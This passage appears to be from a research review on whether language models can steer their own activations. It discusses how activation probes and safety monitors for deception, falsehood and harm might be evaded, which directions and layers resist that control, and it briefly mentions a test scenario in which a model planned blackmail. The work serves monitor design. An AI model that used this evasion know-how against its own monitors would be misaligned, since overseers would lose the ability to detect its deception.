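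*Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* (Gurnani et al., 2026) studied this in simulated networks that moved a cursor to one of eight targets. Each network received the target's position, a signal to start, and continuous feedback about the cursor's distance from the target. After training the networks on an original mapping, the researchers froze the internal connections and retrained only the input weights on new mappings. They measured the gain in the share of targets hit as a fraction of the largest possible gain, so a network that improved from 40% to 94% would score 0.9. The median score was 0.9 for 170 within-manifold mappings and 0.4 for 135 outside-manifold mappings.

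The mappings also differed in controllability. The researchers identified the directions in which feedback could most easily push the activity, then measured how much each mapping overlapped with them. Relative to an easy mapping, the median overlap was 0.71 for within-manifold mappings and 0.29 for outside-manifold ones. The outside-manifold mappings also read directions of lower variance, so this comparison alone can't separate controllability from variance as the explanation.

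A further experiment did separate ease of learning from variance. The researchers added a controller that turned the cursor error into feedback for the main network, using either four or twelve independent signals. On the original task, the main network's activity was similarly low-dimensional in both cases, so outside-manifold mappings were equally far from its high-variance directions. The networks learned these mappings poorly with four signals, but learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold mappings well with twelve. Adding more adjustable weights inside a four-signal controller didn't help. The comparison used only three networks of each design, but it shows that the directions that are easy to learn can change without much change in the variance on ordinary tasks.

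Gurnani and colleagues also retrained the internal connections while leaving the inputs unchanged. The gap between the two kinds of mapping disappeared, and the networks recovered almost completely on both. The result held in a version with about 800 adjustable numbers, close to the 700 in the networks that changed only their inputs, so it wasn't simply due to having more weights to adjust.

The monkeys' activity suggests that fast learning comes from changes in inputs. After learning, 90% of the original variance within the manifold remained in the monkeys, compared with 94% in networks with retrained inputs and 78% in networks with retrained internal connections. The networks with retrained inputs matched the monkeys less well on another measure. Their variance along the original mapping changed by about 40%, while comparable changes in the monkeys were roughly 5–20%.

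### How well the dynamics predict learning

The monkeys learned some within-manifold mappings much better than others, and Gurnani and colleagues argue that dynamics help to explain why. In their simulations, two dynamical measures accounted for 52% of the variation in learning speed and 69% of the variation in improvement on mappings left out of the fit. Models based on angles and variances accounted for 19–26% of the variation in speed and 35–41% of the variation in improvement. All of these figures include the average difference between within-manifold and outside-manifold mappings.

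In *eLife*'s public reviews, one reviewer asked for clearer evidence of how strong some results were. Another pointed out that the researchers had screened the mappings partly by variance, and that the screening criteria might themselves be related to learning speed and controllability. In reply, the researchers tested how well their measures explained differences within each class. The dynamical measures accounted for 19% of the remaining variation in speed and 30% in improvement, while the geometric measures added nothing. The researchers also promised to analyze further how learning relates to initial performance.

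The smaller figures matter for choosing among candidates of the same kind, and they leave most of the variation unexplained. They may also overstate how much one could forecast, because the published figures combine two dynamical measures and only controllability can be measured in advance. The other measure is how the feedback's effect on the network changes during learning, which nobody can calculate until the learning has happened.

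The explanations make different assumptions about what changes:

| Explanation | What changes | Within-manifold mappings | Outside-manifold mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few adjustable inputs | A few commands to a fixed circuit | Learned quickly | Out of reach until the subject uses more commands |
| Poor error signals | Connections inside the circuit | Learned, because the subject can work out useful corrections | Learned poorly unless the error signal improves |
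| Circuit dynamics | Input weights or a controller outside a fixed circuit | Learned at different speeds, depending partly on controllability | Usually learned less well, but learned if inputs can push activity in enough directions |

These explanations can all be partly right. Hennig and colleagues suggest that changes in input support fast learning and changes in synapses support slow learning. Re-aiming with more commands could also produce slow learning, and the experiment by Oby and colleagues doesn't show how much each contributed.

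### Prompts as inputs and training as plasticity

A language model with frozen weights resembles a neural circuit with fixed synapses and changing inputs, and fine-tuning changes the weights as plasticity changes synapses. If the comparison holds, experiments with prompts can show in which directions a model can already move its activations, while fine-tuning may let it produce activations that no prompt had produced before.

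The match is loose even here, because prompting a language model changes no weights, while fast learning in the simulations by Gurnani and colleagues still required changes to weights outside the main circuit or at its input. Prompt tuning is closer to those simulations, since it uses gradient descent to adjust a few input vectors and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The simulations give a builder good reason to measure control directly, but they leave open whether a language model has anything like a four-signal bottleneck. When the words are fixed, earlier context can affect the activations at a token only through the attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 32 heads that produce 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, which is the full width of the residual stream. The architecture therefore doesn't force a bottleneck. Training could still have created one, for instance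 if the heads write very weakly along some directions, and a builder can find out only by testing the model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A monkey has to discover how its neurons affect the cursor, but when engineers train a language model, backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the quantity they want to change. If the training objective includes a penalty on the score w · h, the gradient of that score with respect to h is w. For directions of equal length, this gradient is as large for a late principal component as for an early one. The calculation that gave (9, 1, 0) for the monkey therefore gives (1, 1, 1) here. Low variance along a direction doesn't shrink this gradient, though changes to the weights may still move the activations more easily along some directions than others.

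Training that rewards a model only for avoiding alarms is more like the monkey's situation. The model has to produce some attempts that trigger the alarm and some that don't, because it can't learn from attempts that all earn the same reward. Whether it produces both depends on how its scores are spread around the alarm threshold. Scores along a direction with tiny absolute variance can still fall on both sides of the threshold, so the small variance does not protect the monitor.

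Variance also means something different in a language model. A monkey's neural activity differs from trial to trial even when it intends the same movement, but Hennig and colleagues note that an ordinary artificial network produces the same activity whenever it is given the same input. Apart from rounding, all the variation in a language model's activations at a given layer comes from differences in the text. High variance along a direction therefore shows that some texts change the activation along it, but an instruction missing from the sample might also cause a large change along a direction with low variance.

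Finally, the words a language model writes become part of its input, so a model that reasons before it answers can do something close to giving itself instructions. A monkey sees the cursor move, but it can't write instructions that act on its motor cortex for the rest of the trial. A re-aiming animal may be limited to a few commands, while a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning has made 1,000 choices that could affect its activations over the next sentence.

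## Measuring how far a model can move a given direction

Since neither a model's architecture nor a direction's variance settles how well the model can control that direction, a builder has to run a test. The existing tests borrow from neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and try to change it. For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

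1. Fix a layer and a monitor direction w. Score a sentence by averaging w · h over its tokens.
2. Turn the score into feedback, meaning a label or number that the model reads in the conversation after the sentence.
3. Ask for high scores in some conversations and low scores in others.
4. Subtract the average score in the "low" conversations from the average in the "high" ones, and divide by the standard deviation.

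The result is the control effect. It is easy to calculate, but scores can differ between the two kinds of conversation for reasons other than control, and ruling those out takes most of the work.

### Learning a direction from labelled sentences

Ji-An and colleagues ran this test on seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They derived their directions from 600 sentences about moral and immoral acts in the ETHICS dataset and used another 600 from it for the test.

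Each conversation began with up to 256 sentences, each followed by a label of 1 if the sentence scored above the median along the chosen direction or 0 if it scored below. The researchers never described the direction, so the model had to infer the labels' meaning from the examples. They then asked it to imitate label 0 or label 1 in its next reply. In the free-text version, the model wrote this reply itself. In the fixed-text version, the researchers inserted a randomly chosen sentence as the reply and recorded the activations as the model processed it.

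Half of the conversations used swapped labels, with 0 marking the high-scoring sentences. If a model simply reacted to the digit 1 in the request, and this happened to raise its score, the effect would look like success with the normal labels and failure with the swapped ones, so the two would cancel.

For the control effect, they divided by the standard deviation of scores within the two groups, pooled.

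### Early and late components

Ji-An and colleagues tested eight directions at each of five layers: the logistic regression direction for morality and principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. In free text, control was strongest on the logistic regression direction, weaker on the early components (the average of 1, 2, 4 and 8) and weakest on the late ones (the average of 32, 128 and 512). They show these effects as curves and don't list a value for each component.

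The effects grew with the number of examples and tended to be larger in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B could sometimes push its score on the moral direction beyond the range that ordinary sentences produce. With fixed text, the directions ranked in a similar order, but the effects were much smaller and were close to zero in early layers.

Ji-An and colleagues also checked whether a prompt moved the direction it was aimed at more than it moved others. They call this control precision:

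precision = |effect on the target component| / average |effect| across the tested components

If prompts aimed at one component move it by 0.9 and move the tested components by 0.45 on average, the precision is 2. Average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. The researchers infer that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions. This estimate is rough because it depends on where they set the cut-off and on only seven components.

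Prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did, which complicates using these effects to choose a direction. If prompts built from component 2's own labels move its score by 0.5 standard deviations, and prompts built from the moral direction's labels move it by 0.8, a tester who ran only the first set would underestimate how far the model can move component 2. The result also means that a model can shift a monitor's reading while pursuing some other goal, without any information about the monitor.

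### Why scale doesn't explain the result

The control effect is measured in standard deviations, so the low variance of a late component does not by itself make its control effect small. Multiplying all the activations along component 512 by 100 would increase both the gap between the two groups and the standard deviation a hundredfold, leaving the control effect unchanged. The feedback would also stay the same, because a label only shows which side of the median a sentence falls on. The late components therefore moved less even relative to their own small spread, which is the best direct evidence for the proposal to monitor low-variance directions.

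The model may have failed to move its activations along late components because it hadn't inferred what the labels meant, not because it was unable to move them. In a separate task, Ji-An and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to predict the label of a new sentence, and it was less accurate for later components. A linear classifier with direct access to the activations did much better, so they did contain information about the label. A model that can't identify which sentences score high has little chance of writing one on request, however easily its activations might move. If this explains the failure, the protection could disappear once the model learned about the direction in some other way, such as during training.

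The late components are also hard to estimate from 600 sentences. Component 512 is close to the last one the sample can yield, so it depends heavily on which sentences were sampled. Activations on new sentences probably vary more along it than they did on the original 600. Ji-An and colleagues repeated the label-prediction task on datasets about factual truth, emotion and sycophancy with similar results, but this doesn't remove the sampling problem.

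### The objection that text patterns are enough

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that a model could pass this test without any access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 describe helping strangers and those labelled 0 describe cheating, the model can write another sentence about helping someone, and its activations will resemble those for the sentences labelled 1. Anyone reading the conversation could choose a suitable sentence too.

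They propose a stricter requirement called strict privileged access. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can work the quantity out because its internal states encode it, but a reader who sees only the input and output text can't reliably do so. They point out that inserting the final sentence doesn't meet this requirement. After reading the examples, the model may be preparing to write a kind sentence, and traces of that plan may show up in its activations over whatever sentence the researchers insert.

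This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor themselves, which was the main interest of Ji-An and colleagues. It matters less to someone building a monitor, because the score moves whether or not the objection holds. If a model plans a kind sentence while processing an unkind one, it changes the monitor's score without changing the text, which is what fixed-text control means.

The ranking of directions may partly measure how easy it is to spot the pattern behind each direction's labels. The moral direction may have come first because its labels follow an obvious pattern in the text, and late components last because theirs don't. The effects could also be smaller in practice, since a monitored model doesn't normally see hundreds of labelled examples in deployment.

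### One sentence repeated for fifty turns

To remove the text pattern, Aoki and colleagues told the model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and get the highest score it could. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100, based on the output of a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. They didn't tell the model what the score measured. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B, with about 250 sentences for each probe and five layers per model.

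Each sentence went through three versions of the session. In one, the score rewarded a high probe output. In another, the researchers subtracted the score from 100 to reward a low output. In the third, the scores were random. The sentiment probe's output in the middle layer rose over the session in all three versions. Without the random scores, a tester could easily have mistaken this drift for control by the model.

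The main test compared the last turn of sessions that rewarded high outputs with the last turn of sessions that rewarded low outputs. In 45 of 120 settings, the difference was statistically significant in the direction expected if the models could control the output. Sixty of the settings concerned activations, and 24 of these were significant. The other 60 concerned the model's own answer when asked, for instance, whether the sentence was positive or negative. All the effects were below 0.5. When the researchers repeated the experiment and told the models that a probe on their activations produced the score, 38 settings were significant, and no effect on a probe's output exceeded 0.25.

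In the full results, at least 11 of the 60 activation settings had P values above 0.99, which is another reason for caution. The researchers tested only for differences in the expected direction, so a P value this close to 1 means the score moved clearly the wrong way. Something in the feedback evidently shifted the activations, but not reliably towards a higher score.

One possible cause is the scores shown to the model. Suppose a sentence has a probe output of 60. The model is shown 60 if the score rewards a high output and 40 if it rewards a low one. If seeing higher numbers makes the model's activations register as more positive on a sentiment probe, the two sessions will differ even if the model has no control. This explanation would fit with the sentiment probe producing 24 of the 45 significant results, but Aoki and colleagues didn't test it.

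Effects below 0.5, which psychologists consider small, can matter when a monitor has a strict threshold. If a monitor has a d′ of 3 and the model lowers the monitor's score by half a standard deviation, detection at a 1% false alarm rate falls from 75% to 57%. However, the control effect covers movement in both directions, so a model with an effect of 0.5 might lower the score by only 0.25 standard deviations.

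### Separating feedback from instructions

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, told the model to make the score as high as possible in some sessions and as low as possible in others. The displayed score was the same function of the activations in both cases, so it could not create a gap in the way just described.

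The instruction itself might shift the activations, though, since a conversation about high scores contains different words from one about low scores. The researchers therefore ran matching sessions with the same instructions but random scores. They subtracted the random-score result from the real-score result for each instruction, then compared the two differences. For example, a sentence that starts with a score of 50 might end the session with these scores:

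| | Real scores shown | Random scores shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to raise the score | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Told to lower the score | 54 | 52 | 2 |

A tester who ran only the top left session would see a rise of 8 points. With real scores, the results under the two instructions differ by 4 points. But the instructions alone produce a difference of 3 points, so the feedback accounts for only 1 point. Baldelli and colleagues use this last figure, which they call the objective difference.

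The objective difference measures what a model learns from feedback, which can leave out too much for a builder choosing a monitor direction. If a model could lower its score as soon as it read the instruction, it would do so in the random-score sessions as well, and the subtraction would remove the whole effect. The builder therefore also needs to know the gap between the two instructions in the random-score sessions, which was 3 points in the example.

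### Comparing the model with an outside writer

A score may move as instructed because the model learns from the conversation which sentences score well, uses its own activations to choose sentences, or changes how it processes a sentence. To distinguish the first two, Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences and another, the subject, process them. The writer received scores computed from the subject's activations but had no access to the activations themselves. A model that uses its own activations to choose sentences should therefore do better when it is both writer and subject.

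The test used 42 scores, which the researchers call readouts. They designed most of them to have no obvious connection to the text:

| Type of readout | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept probes | 6 | Sentiment, morality or truthfulness |
| Principal component bands | 12 | A random direction among components 20–200, 200–1,000 or 1,000–3,000 |
| Encoder residuals | 12 | Activations that a separate text-encoding model can't predict from the words |
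| Trajectory geometry | 12 | How sharply or abruptly the activations change from token to token |

Five models served as writer and subject, in all 25 combinations. The writer produced a new sentence of 10 to 20 words on each of a session's 20 turns. The experiment had 168,000 sessions, including the random-score sessions.

Some models are better writers than others, and some subjects have scores that are easier to move. To account for this, the researchers fitted the 20 combinations of different models with

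effect ≈ m + a + b

where m is the average effect, a is the writer's skill, and b is how easily the subject's score moves. The formula then predicts the effect when a model writes for itself. If m is 6, a is 9 and b is 2, the prediction is 17 points. An actual effect of 25 would suggest that the model gained 8 points from access to its own activations.

Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on average and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, while the other three models stayed within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on its own scores than the formula predicted. These results support Aoki and colleagues' objection. The writers could learn what kind of sentence raised or lowered a score by trying sentences and seeing the results, even though the researchers had chosen readouts that were hard to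 guess from the text.

The comparison has little power to rule out a small advantage, since it involves only five models and assumes that skill and susceptibility combine additively. It still implies that any capable writer that sees the score and can try again may learn to move a direction, so a direction isn't safe against free-text control just because the model can't sense its activations along it. Hiding the scores removes this way of learning, though a model might get similar information from repeated alarms or refusals.

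### Holding the words constant

The experiment with outside writers also hints that Gemma and Qwen cannot shift their scores much by processing sentences differently. Their scores hardly moved when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B or OLMo-3.1-32B wrote the sentences, even though the conversation included the instruction and the scores and presented the sentences as the subject's own replies. If Gemma or Qwen could have shifted the scores much through processing alone, they should have done so whoever was writing.

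Baldelli and colleagues then tested this directly in ten models. In each session, they inserted one sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns, and they used 40 different sentences across sessions. Since the model wrote nothing, only the scores could differ between real-score sessions with the same sentence and instruction.

Three models showed a positive objective difference by the last turn, and the other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The researchers had scaled every readout so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of 256 reference sentences were 100 points apart. If scores follow a bell curve, that distance is about 4.65 standard deviations, which gives a rough conversion:

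| Model | Test | Points | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Free text | 24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Free text | 11 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Fixed text | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed text | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Fixed text | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The free-text figures measure the shift from the random-score sessions in the requested direction, while the fixed-text figures measure the gap between results under two instructions. The contrast would be even greater if both used the same measure.

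A shift of 0.08 standard deviations would do little harm to most monitors. For a monitor with a d′ of 3, it would reduce detection at 1% false alarms from 75% to about 72%, even if the model used the whole gap to lower its score. But the figures are averages over all the readouts. In the two Qwen models, readouts a third of the way through the network barely moved, and most of the effect came from those two thirds of the way through. A typical deeper readout therefore probably moved more than the average.

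Telling the two Qwen models how the score was computed made no difference. Gemma showed an effect at the last turn only when given this information.

### What the component bands add

These experiments could have tested a second time whether low-variance directions are harder to control. Baldelli and colleagues found the principal components from 20,000 sentences, so their late components should be much more reliable than those computed from 600. Their bands also reach component 3,000, far beyond the 512th.

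But their published account gives no evidence either way. They plot the fixed-text effect for each readout, but the only pattern they describe is the difference between the two depths. They don't report numbers for the bands or say that one band moved more than another, and the averages over all 42 readouts can't show a difference between bands.

The lowest band also starts at component 20, so the experiment doesn't compare later components with components 1, 2, 4 and 8, where Ji-An and colleagues found the strongest control of any components. Within each band, the researchers drew 100 random directions and kept the two whose scores were hardest to predict from simple features of the sentence, such as its length and the probability the model assigned to it. This selection may have removed the directions that were easiest to control, which would make the bands look more alike. The evidence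 that models control late components less well therefore still comes mainly from Ji-An and colleagues' experiment.

### Trying to fool a safety monitor

Most of the readouts had no practical use, so Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-text test with monitors for six properties: falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. They used eight models and chose sentences that the monitors already scored fairly highly, such as a salesperson's false answer about a dog breed's health. Each monitor combined four weighted averages of the activations instead of using a single direction, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

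Averaged over the six monitors, no model lowered the scores when told to. Qwen3.5-27B had an objective difference of about one point, but this came from raising the score more when told to raise it. Three other models moved slightly the wrong way. This happened mostly when the instructions named the property and suggested a strategy, such as thinking about something unrelated to the deception. An instruction not to reveal something may bring it to mind, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

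In a further version, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before each fixed sentence, which gave them more opportunity to influence their activations. No model had an advantage that lasted across turns, but the uncertainty was several points wide, so the test could have missed effects larger than those in the version without reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B did have a lasting positive effect on the truthfulness monitor alone when the researchers hid what the score measured, but with eight models and six monitors, a few such results could arise by chance.

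The researchers subtracted the random-score sessions here too, so these results measure learning from feedback. Results from tests that rely on instructions alone are more mixed. Baldelli and colleagues cite Kowalski and colleagues, who found that models told not to think about a concept can weaken its trace enough for probes to miss it in most trials. However, the trace falls only to its level when nobody has mentioned the concept. This drop may be enough to undo the effect of mentioning the concept, but it doesn't show that a model could hide a deception it is carrying out.

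The LessWrong post *internal state control is a general property of llms* reports that 14 open-weight models, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, could make a concept more or less present in their activations when instructed to. When a model deliberately underperformed, instructing it to suppress the concept didn't let it evade a deception probe. The post reports no clear trend with model size, whereas Ji-An and colleagues found larger effects in larger models. The models had different tasks in the two tests, so both results may be right. A result from a small model may not carry over to a larger one, and the ten models Baldelli and colleagues tested had only 9 billion to 32 billion parameters.

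### Testing a candidate direction

Each of the main checks addresses a particular mistake:

| Check | How to run it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Repeat each session with scores unrelated to the activations | Treating drift over a long conversation as control |
| Opposite objectives | Ask for high scores and low scores with the same scoring rule | Treating a general reaction to the feedback as control |
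| Fixed text | Insert the same sentence in every session | Treating a change of words as a change in processing |
| Outside writer | Let another model write, with scores from the first model's activations | Treating skilled writing as access to one's own activations |

A builder who only wants to know how far the score can move can skip the outside writer, because the source of the writer's skill doesn't affect the monitor. The other checks take little work by comparison. Free-text and fixed-text results should stay separate, since they have differed by more than a factor of ten in experiments so far.

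Prompts aimed at other directions are worth including because they often moved early components further than prompts aimed at the components themselves. The largest repeatable effect is then a better guide to risk than the average. Testers should confirm it on new sentences, because the largest of many noisy results is usually too high.

Ji-An and colleagues calculated the control effect by dividing the change in score by the standard deviation within the two groups of replies. If a model writes nearly the same sentence every time, that standard deviation shrinks and the control effect grows, even if the score has moved no further. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary sentences and 0.25 across the model's replies, and the model moves the score by 1. Dividing by the replies' standard deviation gives a control effect of 4, while dividing by that of ordinary sentences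 gives 1. A tester who wants to compare control with d′ should therefore divide by the monitor's standard deviation.

Small effects need many sessions or a paired design. With n separate sentences under each instruction, the 95% margin of error for a small control effect is about

1.96 × √(2/n)

For n = 100, this margin is 0.28, far too wide to detect the 0.08 shift that Qwen3.5-27B achieved with fixed text. Narrowing it to 0.08 would take about 1,200 sentences per instruction. Using the same sentences under both instructions reduces the number needed, because most of the variation between sentences cancels. If a sentence's two scores have a correlation of 0.99, about 12 sentences give the same margin. This pairing let Baldelli and colleagues detect such small effects with only 40 sentences.

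Finally, a tester needs evidence that the model was trying. Before the monitor experiments, Baldelli and colleagues let models answer freely and had another model judge whether they were willing to do the task. About 86% of the answers passed, compared with 77% for Qwen3-32B. Inserting the fixed sentence hides any refusal, so a reluctant model looks the same as one without control. To tell them apart, the tester can run the same prompts on a direction the model is known to move, such as one for a simple concept. If the score doesn't move there either, a null result on the candidate direction is weak evidence that the candidate is safe.

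## Choosing the layer and the tokens to read

Besides a direction, the builder of a monitor chooses a layer at which to read the residual stream and which tokens to score. A model's control over its activations varies with both. Reading a layer or tokens that the model controls poorly could protect the monitor much as a less controllable direction would, as long as the property it detects is present there.

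### Twenty-five models on one copying task

The broadest measurements come from Kowalski and colleagues, who ran their copying task on 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 neutral sentences and ten everyday concepts, such as milk or lightning. Their baseline was the concept's level in the activations when the prompt contained no instruction about it. They calculated six measures of control, all in standard deviations except Dial Rank, which is a rank correlation.

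| Measure | What it tests | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Raising the concept above its baseline | 0.74 to 16.06 |
| Suppress | Lowering the concept below its baseline | −0.35 to 1.45 |
| Dial Rank | Putting four requested intensities in the right order | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Temporal Control | Concentrating the concept in one part of the sentence | −0.22 to 6.77 |
| Coverage | Raising the concept on the type of word where the effect is weakest | −0.54 to 4.03 |
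| Layer Targeting | Concentrating the concept in one named layer | −0.035 to 0.054 |

The researchers rescaled each measure so that 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, took the geometric mean G, and reported 2G − 1 as the overall score. Scores ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. No model could target a layer, and hardly any could push a concept far below its baseline. A model with no control on those two measures but full control on the other four would score only about 0.59, so the top score is more impressive than it looks.

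Larger models didn't score higher, and in most families newer models scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B scored well above Llama 3.3 70B (0.346) and the two Llama 4 models (0.326 and 0.317). The researchers suggest that reasoning training or an effect of scale might explain the decline, or that models now control their activations in ways the measures don't detect. During the training of two Olmo models, however, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training aimed at activation control.

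### Raising and lowering a concept

Twenty of the 25 models could raise a concept by more than five standard deviations. This is far more than the 0.08 that Baldelli and colleagues found with fixed text, but the scales differ. The reading for bread varies little across sentences unrelated to bread, so dividing by that variation gives a large number. The instruction also names the concept, which attention heads can carry forward from the prompt.

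Lowering was much harder. Even at the layer with the largest drop, 24 of the models got no further than 0.56 standard deviations below the baseline. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which reached 1.45 although it ranked only 21st overall. The overall score therefore predicts evasion poorly, because evasion depends mainly on lowering. The earlier probe results showed that returning a concept to its baseline can still be enough to evade a monitor. Three other kinds of monitor also missed most suppressed concepts.

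In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed slightly more towards the concept than usual, but they also became shorter, which brought the score w · h back down to baseline. For example, an activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.02 to the monitor direction scores 2. If the length falls to 80 and the cosine rises to 0.025, the score is still 2. If the monitor divided each activation by its length, the score would rise with the cosine. The researchers report this breakdown for only one model, but a builder could test dividing by length with little effort.

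The same distinction may explain why their results differ from those of the experiment on which they based their task. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured cosines in Claude models and found that the cosine for a concept usually stayed above its baseline even when the model was told not to think about that concept.

### Control at different depths

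In 19 of the 25 models, the effect of raising a concept peaked between 85% and 100% of the way through the network. In Gemma 3 27B, which Kowalski and colleagues studied most closely, the effect rose sharply in the second half. In the first half, the model ordered the four intensities about as well as chance. Baldelli and colleagues also found larger effects two thirds of the way through than one third, though they gave models feedback instead of naming a concept.

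Lindsey found a similar pattern in Claude. The gap between instructions to think about a word and instructions not to typically emerged in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the concept's representation had returned to baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the next word. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline at the final layer. The gap also generally appeared in the second half of the 14 open-weight models mentioned in the previous section, at a depth that varied between model families.

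Whether the last few layers are safe to read therefore depends on the model. A monitor there would pick up almost no signal from a deliberately held concept in Claude Opus 4.1, but might pick it up at full strength in many open-weight models.

Lindsey proposes a simple mechanism for this control. Some attention heads probably carry a little of every earlier word forward, and an instruction to think about a word could mark certain tokens as worth more attention, so that these heads carry more of that word forward. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction, while prompts that only mentioned it in a positive or negative phrase produced a smaller gap or none. The researchers who tested the 14 open-weight models favour this account because the effect appeared even in a model with 270 million parameters, which seems unlikely to monitor its own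 states. The account would also help explain the role of depth, since each vector at the first layer holds little more than its own token, and the model needs several layers to read the instruction and act on it.

Asking a model to confine a concept to one named layer had no measurable effect in any of the 25 models. A monitor at a single layer is still vulnerable, because a model that lowers a concept throughout the second half of the network also lowers it at the monitored layer. Keeping the layer secret would not help much. Kowalski and colleagues suggest reading at depths outside the controllable range, which in most models would mean moving the monitor to a shallower layer.

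### The part of an activation that a model can put into words

Even within the controllable depths, models don't control everything equally. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, separate the part of an activation that is ready to influence what the model writes from the rest. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages the effect that a small change in the activation h would have on the final layer, at the same token and all later ones:

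J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

The average covers 1,000 prompts, so it reflects a general tendency rather than how a concept is used in one context. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely to write "orange" at some point, though not necessarily next.

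The J-space contains every activation that is a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it held persistent, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The J-space directions in use change from token to token, and there are more of them than the residual stream has dimensions, so together they typically span the whole space. The J-space's small share of the variance therefore doesn't contradict Ji-An and colleagues' finding that models have most control over high-variance directions. It also means a builder can't separate the J-space from everything else by keeping some principal components and dropping others.

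Models can change what is in the J-space on request. When Claude copied a sentence about a painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first in the lens reading at several layers. The target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared more often when the prompt called it irrelevant, but less often than when the prompt asked for it. In two of three tasks, merely mentioning a concept had nearly as much effect as asking the model to focus on it, so some of the apparent deliberate control is just a reaction to the word.

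Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could move a probe outside the J-space. For each of four properties, they built a probe from real examples and removed the part of its direction that lay in the J-space. They told the model to imagine that a text had a property it lacked, for instance that a piece of JavaScript was Python, using 24 texts per property. The instruction typically raised the lens reading for the property's name by several standard deviations, but moved the trimmed probe by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property moved the trimmed probe by three to six standard deviations.

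The trimmed probe thus responded to the property and was largely unaffected by the instruction, which is what a monitor builder wants. However, the properties were programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, all of which are visible in the text. The instruction was also to imagine an absent property, whereas a model evading a monitor would try to hide one that is present.

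Leaving out the J-space could also remove the evidence a monitor needs. In a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, words such as "leverage" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. If models plan deception mostly in the part of their activations they can put into words, a probe that excludes the J-space may miss it. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all such planning happens there, and suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space. A probe that excludes the J-space might be better at detecting that kind of misbehaviour.

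### Whether the property is readable at shallower layers

For deception, the layers that models control least are also the least informative. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions. They trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through, and declined slightly after that. The best layer was thus in the second half of the layers, where models have most control, but before the depths where Kowalski and colleagues usually found the largest effects.

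The answer a model is about to give becomes readable at an earlier layer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), probes predicted a model's answer whether it was instructed to be truthful or to deceive. The probes did best around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, no more than halfway through either model. To detect a lie, though, a monitor also needs some way to tell what the model takes to be true.

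Harmful requests can be detected even earlier. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), a probe's accuracy was lowest in shallow layers, at 76%, and reached 93% in later ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average reading along a harm direction rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones.

Some of the accuracy at early layers may come from vocabulary. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label. A shallow probe that detects alarming words would do well on such data but could miss a harmful request in innocent language. To prevent this, they built pairs of examples that differ only in the few words that decide the label, such as a request about printing "twenty pound notes" and the same request about "stage money". A builder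 who wants to move a monitor to a shallower layer should compare layers on this kind of data.

A reading from an early layer may also describe the request rather than the model's response to it. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that skip some layers to save compute. Harmful intent was detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe. A monitor for dangerous requests can therefore read an earlier layer than a monitor for the model's decision to comply.

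The right depth can differ between two probes on the same models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined six models that misbehaved broadly after fine-tuning on narrow tasks. Probes for harmful behaviour did best around layers 32 to 48, while probes for the models' self-assessments had an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 8 onward.

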